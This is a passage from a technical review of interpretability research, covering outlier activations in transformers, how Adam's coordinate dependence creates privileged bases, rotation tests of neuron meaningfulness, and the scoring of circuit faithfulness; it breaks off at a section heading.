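Massive activations are closely connected to attention. The shares of attention that a head gives to different tokens must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to copy must still attend to something, usually the first token. Kaul and colleagues changed the attention formula so that the shares could add up to less than 1. In a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters, this lowered the kurtosis at the first token from 515 to 175, but the average for the other tokens hardly changed, going from 142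 to 144.

Newer models show the same separation. GPT-OSS, which gives heads a learned alternative to attending to the first token, has no massive activations, but Qiu and colleagues found that some of its coordinates are still unusually large at nearly all tokens. In Qwen3-235B, however, both kinds of outlier occur in coordinate 1423, which exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is consistently large at most others.

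The 20 to 60 coordinates that Elhage and colleagues counted could include some that are large only at the first token. The first token has less effect on their average kurtosis. If they averaged over whole texts of 1,024 tokens, as in their outlier count, a first token with the highest possible kurtosis of about 1,280 would raise the average by only about 1.25. It has more effect on the measure that He and colleagues use, which averages squared activations over tokens before comparing coordinates. A value of 2,000 at one token in 1,024 counts as much as a value of about 62 at every token. Some of the improvement they got from removing normalisation may therefore have come from the first token.

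Both kinds of outlier act largely as constants. Setting the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero lowered its average accuracy on a set of tasks from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their average values changed almost nothing. Dettmers and colleagues noticed that almost all their outliers were either always positive or always negative, which would fit a constant offset.

Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026) tested an outlier dimension directly in *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*. Their 1.3-billion-parameter transformer had one dominant coordinate, with roughly the same value at every token. Removing it from the input to the attention blocks raised perplexity by 2,765%. Replacing it with its average over tokens raised perplexity by only 7.9%, so the model used the coordinate mainly as a fixed offset.

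## How the Adam optimizer singles out coordinates

Adam's path depends on the coordinates in which the network stores its weights. This is because Adam divides each weight's step by a measure of the recent size of that weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight.

### Adam's update

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. If g is the weight's gradient at the current step, the update works as follows:

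1. Update the average gradient: m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, where β₁ is usually about 0.9.
2. Update the average squared gradient: v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², where β₂ is usually about 0.999.
3. Correct both averages for having started at zero.
4. Change the weight by −ηm / (√v + ε). Here η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

At the first step, the corrected averages are g and g², so each weight moves by about η, up or down, however large its gradient is.

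Suppose a network has two weights and the gradient is (3, 4). Gradient descent steps along −(3, 4), while Adam's first step is −η(1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), gradient descent steps along −(5, 0), which is still −(3, 4) in the original coordinates. Adam's first step becomes −η(1, 0), which is −η(0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates, so Adam moves in a different direction even though the loss and the starting point are the same.

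In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) traces this difference to the squaring in step 2. Squaring the entries of (3, 4) gives (9, 16), which the same rotation turns into (18.2, 2.4), but rotating first and then squaring gives (25, 0). Reordering the entries and flipping their signs only reorders the squares. For example, (−4, 3) has the squares (16, 9).

Adam's path therefore doesn't depend on the order or signs of the coordinates, but it does depend on other rotations. Adam allows nearly the same changes of coordinates as an MLP's nonlinearity does, and for a similar reason, because it applies a nonlinear function to each weight's gradients separately. Singh proves that no update rule that applies a fixed nonlinear function to each gradient entry can be rotation-equivariant.

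### Optimizers whose path rotates with the weights

*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) defines rotation equivariance by comparing two training runs. One starts from weights w and minimises a loss f(w). The other starts from Rw, where R is a rotation, and minimises f(Rᵀw), which is the same loss in rotated coordinates. An optimizer is rotation-equivariant if the weights in the second run are always R times those in the first.

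Gradient descent passes this test. By the chain rule, the gradient in the second run is R∇f(w), so the next point is Rw − ηR∇f(w) = R(w − η∇f(w)). Momentum doesn't change the result, because it only adds up past gradients with fixed weights.

SGD shouldn't produce outlier dimensions. If the initial weights are independent Gaussians, every rotated version of the residual stream is equally likely at the start. If the architecture also treats all rotations alike, an equivariant optimizer like SGD keeps them equally likely throughout training. As Caples and Neuhaus point out, SGD doesn't push features away from the axes, but there are so many other directions that features are very unlikely to align with the axes from a random start.

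Muon, a newer optimizer, also takes a step that rotates with the gradient, even though, like Adam, it does much more than rescale the gradient. It writes the averaged gradient of a weight matrix as PΣQᵀ, where P and Q contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains the amount of stretching along each. It then replaces all the nonzero amounts with 1, which leaves PQᵀ. If we rotate the gradient by R, it becomes RPΣQᵀ, and Muon's step becomes RPQᵀ, which is the original step rotated by R.

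Singh classifies gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo (another optimizer that works on whole matrices) and "scalar-Adam" as equivariant. Scalar-Adam is a version of Adam that divides all the weights' steps by one shared number. Adam itself, RMSProp, signSGD, Lion and Adafactor are not equivariant.

Singh also tested this inside attention heads, where rotating the queries and keys together leaves the attention scores unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two networks in a pair computed the same function at the start and saw the same data in the same order, but one started with its queries and keys rotated.

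With Adam, the networks' outputs differed after a single update, by four orders of magnitude more than in a control pair where Singh had perturbed the weights by about 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, the product of the query and key matrices differed between the networks by 56% of its size. A rotation can't explain this, since it would leave the product unchanged. With SGD and scalar-Adam, the pairs stayed as close as their controls. Muon's pairs drifted apart later in training, but so did its controls, which suggests that rounding errors were the cause.

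This experiment shows that Adam's path depends on the basis, but not that Adam pushes features onto the axes. In the example with two weights, Adam's first step was closer to the diagonal than the gradient was. The broken symmetry makes outliers on the axes possible but doesn't explain why they form there. Caples and Neuhaus list the exact mechanism as an open question.

He et al. offer a partial explanation. They expanded the change in kurtosis at each update in powers of the learning rate and found that the higher-order terms contributed most to the growth in kurtosis. This fits their finding that smaller learning rates produce weaker outliers, but the expansion doesn't predict which coordinates will become outliers or what the network will use them for.

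### Replacing Adam in language models

Caples and Neuhaus trained a transformer with 12 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. They measured excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, so a Gaussian has a value of 0. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 during training with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD plus momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which was practical only because the model was so small. Both models ended at the same loss, so the outliers weren't necessary for that level of performance.

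Kaul and colleagues compared more optimizers on a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters. They used ordinary kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian. All the models in the table use a single shared gain in the normalising step and the modified attention formula that lets a head attend to nothing.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
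| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

RMSProp divides by √v, as Adam does, but doesn't average the gradient. It still produces outliers, so the division is enough to cause them, though they are stronger with Adam. SGD with momentum ended with a lower perplexity than Adam and a kurtosis of only 5, so a model can learn to predict text well without forming outliers. Plain SGD couldn't show this, because it predicted text much worse than Adam and might not have learned enough to form them. The run with momentum had trained for eight times as long, so extra training didn't produce outliers either. Momentum is equivariant, so symmetry doesn't explain why the kurtosis was 5 rather than 3.

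Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam, which combines Adam's speed with low kurtosis without modifying the network itself. For each set of weights, OrthoAdam uses a random rotation Q that stays fixed throughout training. At every step, it multiplies the gradient by Q, computes Adam's averages and the division in the rotated coordinates, and multiplies the resulting update by Qᵀ before applying it.

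OrthoAdam still has preferred axes, so it isn't rotation-equivariant. But these axes are random and differ between weight matrices, so the matrices that write to the residual stream don't share preferred coordinates. The 2023 model with independent rotations had little excess kurtosis for much the same reason. Outliers therefore seem to depend on whether Adam's axes line up across the network, rather than on whether the optimizer adapts its steps at all.

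In their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, using OrthoAdam together with the modified attention formula reduced kurtosis at the first token from 1,657 to 3.1, and the average for the other tokens from 352 to 3.0. Perplexity hardly changed, going from 13.4 to 13.3. In a 130-million-parameter model with OrthoAdam but the usual attention formula, kurtosis was still 446 at the first token and 20 elsewhere.

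The shared gain was also necessary. When Kaul and colleagues gave each coordinate its own gain again, kurtosis was 381 with OrthoAdam, higher than the 230 they had measured with Adam. Separate gains are part of the architecture, so they still single out the coordinates when the optimizer changes. Adam can produce outliers without separate gains, but it isn't the only possible cause.

### Other ways to reduce outliers

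He et al. weakened Adam's dependence on individual weights by increasing ε. When ε is much larger than √v, Adam divides every weight's step by nearly the same number, so it behaves more like SGD with momentum. In a 7-billion-parameter model, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ reduced peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 but slowed training considerably.

They had more success with SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates that it fits to the gradients during training. In a 125-million-parameter model with LayerNorm, Adam's best perplexity was 15.19, with a kurtosis of 43.6, while SOAP reached 14.80 with a kurtosis of 5.1. They calculated kurtosis in their own way, so these values aren't comparable with those in the table. Since removing the normalising steps also reduced outliers, they suggest that extreme outliers arise when normalisation interacts with Adam's separate step sizes.

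Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tried Muon at a larger scale. They trained several versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each. Muon takes a lot of compute to run on the embedding matrix, so most versions still used Adam there. To keep outliers from spreading out of the embedding, they added a learned matrix between it and the stream, so that Adam no longer updates the embedding in the stream's coordinates. They added another such matrix before the final layer. The table gives excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian.

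| Training set-up | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam throughout | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embedding | 1,575 |
| Muon throughout | 361 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embedding, plus learned matrices | 703 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embedding, plus a shared gain | 67 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embedding, plus both changes | 0.04 |

Replacing Adam in most of the network had surprisingly little effect by itself. Park and colleagues conclude that outliers spread through the whole network once they form anywhere in it. Only the full combination kept excess kurtosis near 0 throughout training, and its perplexity was slightly lower than with Adam (11.2 versus 11.4). They then trained such a model on a trillion tokens without outliers appearing, and training took about 2% longer than with Adam. A large language model therefore doesn't need outlier dimensions, at least at this size.

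*Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) found a less consistent pattern when it compared the ratio of the largest activation to the median one across six optimizers, on models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Muon had the lowest ratio, as one would expect. But Shampoo had the highest, above even AdamW, a common variant of Adam, although Shampoo is equivariant and AdamW is not. Higher learning rates increased the ratio with every optimizer.

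Their measurements come from the end of the network, where He and colleagues rarely found the most extreme outliers, so the ranking might differ in earlier layers. The result still counts against judging an optimizer by its equivariance alone. Equivariance rules out a preference for the axes only if nothing else, such as a set of gains, singles them out, and it doesn't limit how large activations become.

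### Privilege from training and privilege from architecture

These experiments separate two reasons a basis can be privileged. Privilege that comes from the architecture does not depend on the optimizer. If the privilege comes only from training, the axes have unusual statistics because of how the network reached its weights, but the network could compute the same function in other coordinates.

In a model with a shared gain, the residual stream's privileged basis comes only from training. Rotating the outliers away afterwards leaves the predictions unchanged, and training with OrthoAdam can produce a similarly good model without them. High kurtosis is therefore evidence about how a network was trained and doesn't show that the architecture needs those axes. The outliers are consistent with the symmetry argument because that argument concerns which functions a network can compute after a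 rotation, while Adam affects which of many equivalent sets of weights training finds.

The standard axes help Adam. When Maes and colleagues ran Adam in randomly rotated coordinates without changing the network, GPT-2 trained 16% more slowly and an image transformer 96% more slowly. The standard axes aren't the best available, though, because GPT-2 trained faster than usual when they chose the rotation from the singular vectors of each layer's gradient. Neither result shows that the trained network depends on the standard axes.

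### What ablating the outliers does

Outlier dimensions can still be important in a model that has them. *BERT Busters* (2021) disabled them in the language model BERT by setting their LayerNorm gain and offset to zero. This changed less than 0.001% of BERT's weights but severely damaged its predictions, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen dimensions had almost no effect. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links BERT's outliers to token frequency.

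*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found a more specific role for outliers in the last layer of newer models, where they seem to steer the models towards frequent words. Setting the outliers to zero sharply reduced accuracy in most models, whereas zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed it by more than 0.1%. Without the outliers, most models also predicted a wider variety of tokens.

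A nearly constant coordinate could give each possible next token a roughly fixed bonus or penalty, because the final matrix multiplies the coordinate by a different weight for each token. A bonus for common words would improve predictions, since those words are a good guess in most contexts. This explanation is an inference, but it fits Nazari and colleagues' finding that replacing their model's dominant coordinate with its average did much less harm than setting it to zero. Zeroing removes the constant along with any information about the particular text, so the harm it does overstates how much information the coordinate carries.

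Some outliers, however, vary with the input. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) reports that in four fine-tuned models, including GPT-2, comparing a single outlier dimension with a threshold was enough to perform a task with only a marginal loss of accuracy. A constant coordinate could not distinguish inputs in this way. The outliers also stayed in the same dimensions after fine-tuning, whatever the task.

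An explanation of why one of these models prefers common words may therefore have to cite an outlier dimension, because interventions show that the dimension has a large effect. But a language model doesn't necessarily need such a dimension to prefer common words, since another model could spread the same bonus over many coordinates.

Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in attention. Their model without outliers still had heads that attended mostly to the first token, so this behaviour doesn't depend on outliers. The large values in these heads' queries and keys sat in a few coordinates in the model trained with Adam, but were spread over many in the model without outliers.

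### Does Adam also affect MLP neurons?

The MLP's nonlinearity makes neurons a privileged basis under any optimizer. Adam also scales the update to each of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights separately, so it could make neurons more distinct than the nonlinearity alone would.

There is little direct evidence about this. *S2D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026) reports large outliers among the values entering the MLP nonlinearity in image models. The outliers grew from CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP2, each trained more extensively than the last. The paper attributes the growth to prolonged training with AdamW, but the models also differ in other ways. Large outliers remained after fine-tuning a SigLIP2 model with Muon. This is consistent with Caples and Neuhaus's guess that switching from Adam to SGD late in training wouldn't remove a privileged basis, though they were guessing about the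 residual stream. A neuron with very large activations also needn't have a clear meaning.

*NerVE* (2026) compared optimizers in an image classifier built from MLPs and found that Adam concentrated the variation in the MLP activations in fewer directions than SGD did. Rotating the activations doesn't change this measurement, so it can't show whether those directions lay along neurons. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that small networks trained with Adam relied on a wider range of features than those trained with SGD, which more often learned a simple linear rule. The optimizer can therefore change which features a network learns, but this result also doesn't show whether each feature gets its own neuron.

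We can work out part of what an equivariant optimizer would leave in place from the gradient. For one token, the gradient of neuron i's incoming weights is

f′(zᵢ) (dᵢ · e) x

where x is the MLP's input, zᵢ is the neuron's value before the nonlinearity, dᵢ is its column of D, and e is the gradient of the loss with respect to the MLP output. For a ReLU, f′(zᵢ) is 0 whenever the neuron is off, so a neuron learns only from tokens that activate it. A neuron that starts out slightly more responsive to French will get more of its updates from French text. This is true before any optimizer processes the gradient, so replacing Adam with SGD or Muon wouldn't remove it. It is an inference, however, that this feedback is strong enough to give real neurons clear meanings.

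Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) show in *Revenge of Monosemanticity* that neurons in simple MLPs can specialise. They generated data in 25 clusters, with the correct output depending on a different direction in each. In a ReLU network, about 16% of the active neurons had incoming weights that closely matched one cluster's directions. About two thirds of these drew more than half of their total squared activation from that cluster. Neurons also specialised when the clusters' directions didn't lie along the input coordinates, so an optimizer's preference for the input axes can't fully explain the specialisation.

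The activation function made a large difference to how cleanly neurons specialised. With ReGLU, a gated version of the ReLU, 96% of the specialised neurons drew most of their squared activation from one cluster, compared with 46% for GELU. This supports the view that architecture affects specialisation, though the data were artificial and the clusters well separated.

Adam might still have an effect, particularly on rare features. Suppose a weight has a gradient of size g on a fraction p of steps and zero on the others. Its average gradient is pg, so with p = 1%, SGD moves it on average 100 times more slowly than a weight that always has the gradient g. Adam divides by the root of the average squared gradient, which is √p × g, so its average step is roughly √p times the learning rate, and the rare weight moves only about 10 times more slowly. This could help a neuron specialise in something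 uncommon, such as a particular town. But it could also help a neuron that already has a main feature acquire a second, rare one, so we can't tell from this calculation whether Adam makes neurons cleaner.

OrthoAdam could be used to test whether Adam makes neurons easier to describe than random directions, because it mixes the gradients of different neurons before rescaling them. One could train the same language model with Adam and with OrthoAdam to the same loss, then compare how well people can describe neurons and random directions in each. If the neurons' advantage were smaller with OrthoAdam, some of it would have come from Adam. If it were the same size, the nonlinearity and the data would be likelier causes.

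## Do single coordinates carry more meaning than random directions?

An MLP's nonlinearity makes its neurons a privileged basis, and the Adam optimizer can do the same for the coordinates of the residual stream, but neither guarantees that a single neuron or coordinate is meaningful. Researchers have to measure whether features line up with these axes, and one way is to rotate the axes.

### How the rotation test works

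Suppose a layer has 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates that all vary by the same amount, and one of them exactly tracks whether a text is in French. A random rotation spreads that signal over all 1,000 new coordinates. A typical new coordinate has a correlation of about 0.03 with French, and the best one has about 0.1. The information is still there, but we can no longer read it from a single coordinate. If the French signal had been spread over many coordinates from the start, a random rotation would have made little difference.

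The test compares how well single coordinates match some target before and after a random rotation. The target can be a list of human concepts, another network or brain recordings. If the match gets worse, the network's own (native) axes fit the target better than random axes do. The native axes could still be far from the best ones, so the more informative studies also search for the best rotation. The test is also correlational, so a coordinate could perfectly track whether text is in French even if no later layer used it.

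### Why two early studies disagreed

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared units with random directions in image classifiers. They found the images that activated a unit most strongly, looked for a common feature, and did the same for random directions in the same layer. In both a handwritten-digit network and AlexNet, the images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a unit. They concluded that the meaning lay in the space as a whole rather than in individual units.

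In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) reached the opposite conclusion with a stricter measure. They used images in which people had labelled regions with more than a thousand concepts, including objects, textures and colours. For each unit, they marked the image locations where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared the marked area with the labelled area for each concept. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover. If a unit marks 100 pixels and lamps cover 100, with an overlap of 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. A unit counted as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score was above 0.04.

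They then rotated the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and partial rotations produced smaller drops. The rotated layer is just as useful for classification, because the next layer can undo the rotation. A longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in both networks it rotated.

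The two studies probably disagree because they set very different standards. Similar images have similar activation vectors, so the images farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another, and a person who can make up a label afterwards will usually find one. Szegedy and colleagues gave both units and random directions some labels that contained an "or", such as "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". Bau and colleagues fixed their concepts in advance, and a unit lost points both for marking places where the concept was absent and for missing places where it was present. A random direction whose top few images all show lamps can still miss most lamps. Bau and colleagues also counted distinct concepts, so a rotated layer scores poorly if many of its coordinates pick up the same concept.

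I'd trust the 2017 result more, since it used a fixed criterion and a much larger share of each unit's activations.

AlexNet also applies a ReLU to each unit in this layer, so the result is direct evidence about axes that a nonlinearity privileges. The result depends on which concepts were labelled, because a unit that detects an unlabelled concept is not counted.

Neurons can be easier to interpret than random directions but harder to interpret than well-chosen ones. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared the 256 neurons in an early layer of an image classifier with 256 directions that they found by clustering the layer's activations. The directions scored higher on an automatic measure of how similar the five images that most activated each neuron or direction were to one another. Like Szegedy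 and colleagues' approach, this measure is limited because it uses only a few extreme images.

### Twelve language models

de Varda and colleagues made both comparisons in language models with up to 3 billion parameters. The 12 models came from six families, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. All the measurements concern the residual stream rather than MLP neurons. The procedure, which they took from earlier work on vision and hearing, runs as follows:

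1. Run the model on a set of texts and record the value of every coordinate for each text.
2. For each unit of the target, find the one coordinate whose values correlate with it most strongly, whether positively or negatively.
3. Measure the correlation of that pair on texts held back from step 2, and average over all the target's units.
4. Repeat with randomly rotated coordinates, and with a rotation that gradient descent has adjusted to make the score as high as possible.

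When the target was another language model, the average score was 0.27 on native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. A single coordinate accounted for roughly 7% of the variation in its match before rotation and 6% after. The difference is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models. Two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random seeds matched better, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by about as much as it did for models from different families.

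This average doesn't show how many coordinates recur across models. Several target units may share the same best match, so a modest number of unusually consistent coordinates could produce much of the gain.

The second target was brain activity, recorded with fMRI while people read sentences. Rotation lowered the score from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, again for all 12 models. The correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy. Even at the most reliable brain locations, responses to the same sentences in two sessions had an average correlation of only 0.09 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second.

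The third set of targets consisted of linguistic properties that people can name. The table shows how much better native axes did than random ones, and how well the best rotation did.

| Property | Gain over random axes | Models with a gain | Score of the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on made-up words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
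| Category membership (caterpillars are insects, not gems) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory associations of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional associations of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The best rotation beat the native axes for every model and every target. The gap was large when the targets were linguistic properties or other models, and smaller when they were brain data. With all the language-responsive locations included, the brain scores in the first experiment were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation, so the native axes were about a third of the way from random to the best rotation. de Varda and colleagues call the coordinates "partially canonical".

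A single rotation fitted to all the linguistic tasks together did almost exactly as well as a separate rotation for each property, so the best rotation's advantage over the native axes depends little on being able to change from one property to the next. But those tasks involve only 23 separate quantities, and even the smallest of these models has hundreds of coordinates, so one rotation has enough room to give each quantity its own axis. The result shows that better axes exist for these properties, but it leaves open whether any rotation would suit the thousands of other things a language model represents. Superposition would make it impossible to give every feature its own axis.

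### Where the residual stream's advantage comes from

The native axes also allow sparser readouts. de Varda and colleagues trained a linear model to predict each property from all the coordinates and measured the kurtosis of its weights, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. In every network they tested, kurtosis was higher on the native axes than after random rotations. They suggest that concentrating information could reduce interference between features, but they didn't test that. The network's later layers may also read these properties differently from the researchers' linear model.

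A few residual stream coordinates are known outliers, but their size alone does not raise the matching score, because correlation ignores scale. The researchers also excluded the first token of each sentence, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because activations there were often orders of magnitude larger and had inflated the results.

Most of the advantage develops during training. The evidence comes from pairs of Pythia models that differed in random seed and data order, compared at five sizes and 29 points in training. At the start, the native axes' advantage over random directions averaged 0.003, which was not significantly different from zero. By the end it had reached 0.014, with the largest increase after about 60 billion tokens. This is consistent with the view that Adam is a source of privilege in the residual stream, but the gains in a normalising step could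 also contribute. Each coordinate has its own gain, and these usually all start at 1, so they would distinguish the coordinates only once training had changed them.

de Varda and colleagues offer another possibility that involves MLP neurons. If a residual stream coordinate gets most of its input from a few neurons, it could inherit their tuning, and if those neurons recur across models, so would the coordinate. Nobody can infer from the residual stream results alone that this happens, but it is testable: one could check whether the coordinates that match best across models are the ones with the most concentrated input.

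### Stronger alignment in vision and hearing

The matching procedure comes from a project on perception. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that axes are consistent between people, between artificial networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between those networks and the brain. According to de Varda and colleagues, the full 2026 version of the study found native axes much closer to the best rotation than they are in language models.

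One explanation is that language requires more mixing, because one vector has to represent grammar, word meaning and the topic of the conversation at once. de Varda and colleagues favour this idea, though they leave the question open. A simpler explanation is that the two studies looked at different kinds of layer. Khosla and colleagues studied convolutional networks, which usually apply a nonlinear function to each unit, whereas no such function acts on the residual stream.

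Evidence from image transformers suggests that the kind of layer doesn't fully determine whether single coordinates carry more meaning than random directions. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, predicted one person's brain activity from the outputs of transformer layers, which don't pass through an elementwise nonlinearity. They then repeated the prediction using only the few coordinates with the most weight. In some models, a small set of native coordinates did as well as a small set of principal components, and much better than randomly rotated ones. Among models with the same architecture, this effect was stronger in those that had learned to match images with captions, or had learned from unlabelled images, than in those trained to classify ImageNet.

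So single coordinates can carry much more meaning than random directions even without a nonlinearity. If the same is true of language models, a high score for MLP neurons wouldn't by itself show that the nonlinearity caused it.

### Moving the privileged axes

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested the role of the nonlinearity by designing activation functions that act along directions other than the neuron axes. In one small network with 24 neurons, the function acted along 48 privileged directions. If the activation function matters, activations should gather around these directions rather than the neuron axes.

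Bird measured this by sweeping a cone through the planes between pairs of privileged directions and recording what fraction of the activation vectors fell inside it. After training, the fraction rose and fell as the cone passed the new directions, showing that activations clustered around them. There was no such pattern before training, and activations didn't cluster around the standard axes either. The networks were trained by gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, and had no normalising steps. Bird also measured the activations before the function acted on them, so the function's shape couldn't have pushed them into place directly. Training must have changed the earlier weights so that they produced this clustering.

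Bird's result is the cleanest evidence that a nonlinearity can cause activations to align with privileged directions, which the symmetry argument alone doesn't establish. But the experiments used small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce images of digits and simple objects, and the activations seemed to use only some of the privileged directions. Clustering along a direction also doesn't show that the direction has a meaning. Bird found some neurons that responded to human categories, but says that alignment across a whole dataset only suggests that single neurons stand for single concepts.

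Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether certain axes help a network perform its task. They trained 180 image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. The matching networks were more accurate at every layer tested, especially the deeper ones. The researchers interpret this as support for the idea that particular axes suit a network's nonlinearities. But their measure of alignment also depends on what the layer represents as a whole, so the networks trained to avoid the reference axes may have lost useful information as well.

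### Do separately trained networks find the same neurons?

If the nonlinearity and the task determined the best axes, networks trained separately should learn the same neurons in a different order. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found that they often don't. Like Godfrey and colleagues, they first confirmed that retraining the later layers can't compensate for a random rotation. Rotating successive layers was about as harmful as replacing them with random ones.

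They then paired up the neurons of two image classifiers to maximize the total correlation. The correlation was well short of perfect and stayed nearly constant as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. For all but the narrowest networks, it was lower between two trained networks than between two untrained ones. Many different sets of axes can therefore support the same performance, even though a network's own set can't easily be replaced with a random one.

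Early layers seem to influence which set a network ends up with. When Brown and colleagues gave a new network the first two blocks of an old one and trained the rest from scratch, the later neurons of the two networks matched much better.

These results are compatible with the rotation tests because Brown and colleagues didn't compare the match between native neurons with the match after a rotation. Two networks could agree poorly on their neurons and still agree better than on random axes, as the language models did, with 0.27 for neurons and 0.25 for random axes.

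Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that neurons in two networks must match under certain conditions. Suppose that, at two consecutive layers, the inputs to the nonlinearity in one network are an affine function of those in the other (multiplication by a matrix plus a constant vector). Then every neuron the first network uses for the task has a counterpart in the second, up to a change of scale.

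The proof for ReLUs relies on the point where each neuron switches on. If a layer has inputs (x, y) and y stays at 1 while x increases from −2 to 2, the first neuron's activation, ReLU(x), bends at x = 0. In a second network whose axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the neurons switch where x + y = 0 and where y − x = 0. Their activations therefore bend at x = −1 and x = 1 and are straight at 0. Adding and rescaling functions that are straight at 0 can't produce a bend there. If the next layers of both networks use these neurons, no affine map can relate them, which contradicts the second assumption. The axes must therefore have matched.

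A neuron counts as used if its input crosses zero on the task's data and the next layer gives it some weight. If solving the task requires at least m used neurons in a layer of d, at least m/d of the neurons must have counterparts. For example, if a task needs 60 neurons in a layer of 100, at least 60% must have counterparts. The guarantee weakens as the layer gets wider, which may be why very wide classifiers on an easy dataset, like those of Brown and colleagues, needn't converge.

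Yamins and Nayebi also extend the theorem to networks that are only approximately related. Their summary, "hard tasks cause privileged axes", omits the nonlinearity, without which a hard task would not privilege any axes. The theorem also doesn't show what a neuron represents, because neurons could match across two networks even if each one responded to a pair of unrelated features. It doesn't apply to the residual stream, so it can't explain the advantage that de Varda and colleagues measured there.

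### The test on MLP activations

The rotation experiments on language models described here concern the residual stream, while the evidence on units with their own nonlinearity comes from image networks. De Varda and colleagues say explicitly that their results only complement the case for MLP neurons. They cite other work on MLP neurons, including *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2024), which is closer to the question of whether neurons recur. The GPT-2 comparison by Theus and colleagues also bears on that question, since matching neurons one to one worked well but allowing them to mix worked better.

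A full test would score native neurons, random rotations and the best rotation against the same targets, using MLP activations from several language models. It would also need untrained models as a control, because Brown and colleagues found that untrained networks can match each other surprisingly well. A high score after training might therefore have little to do with what the networks learned.

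## Do neurons yield smaller and more faithful circuits than learned features?

A coordinate can track a property that no later layer uses, so correlations alone can't show whether neurons are good units of explanation. Circuits are a more direct test. A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. Researchers check a circuit by ablating everything else in the model. They had mostly built circuits from attention heads and whole MLPs, or from SAE features, because they believed neurons were too hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues tested that belief and found that circuits of neurons could be about as small and accurate as circuits of SAE features, though not smaller.

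### Scoring a circuit

Suppose a model has to choose between "are" and "is" after "The parents". Its score, m, is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one, where a logit is the number a model gives each possible next token before it converts these numbers to probabilities. Let m(M) be the average score of the full model, m(C) the score when only the circuit C works normally, m(C̄) the score when everything except C works normally, and m(∅) the score when no unit does. Then:

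faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a low value means that the circuit is complete and little of the behaviour remains without it.

For example, suppose the full model scores 5 and the fully ablated one scores 1. If the circuit alone scores 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. If the rest of the model scores 1.4 without the circuit, completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.1. Both measures are necessary because a model may have two copies of a mechanism. A circuit containing one copy could be faithful, but the model would still perform well without it because the other copy would remain.

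Arora and colleagues ablate units by setting them to their averages, which preserves anything that is the same in every sentence. A faithful circuit therefore explains why the model ranks "are" above "is" after a plural noun, but it doesn't have to explain how the model predicts that a verb comes next. They also leave the attention heads intact when the units are neurons, so these circuits explain only what the MLPs contribute.

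### Choosing between singular and plural verbs

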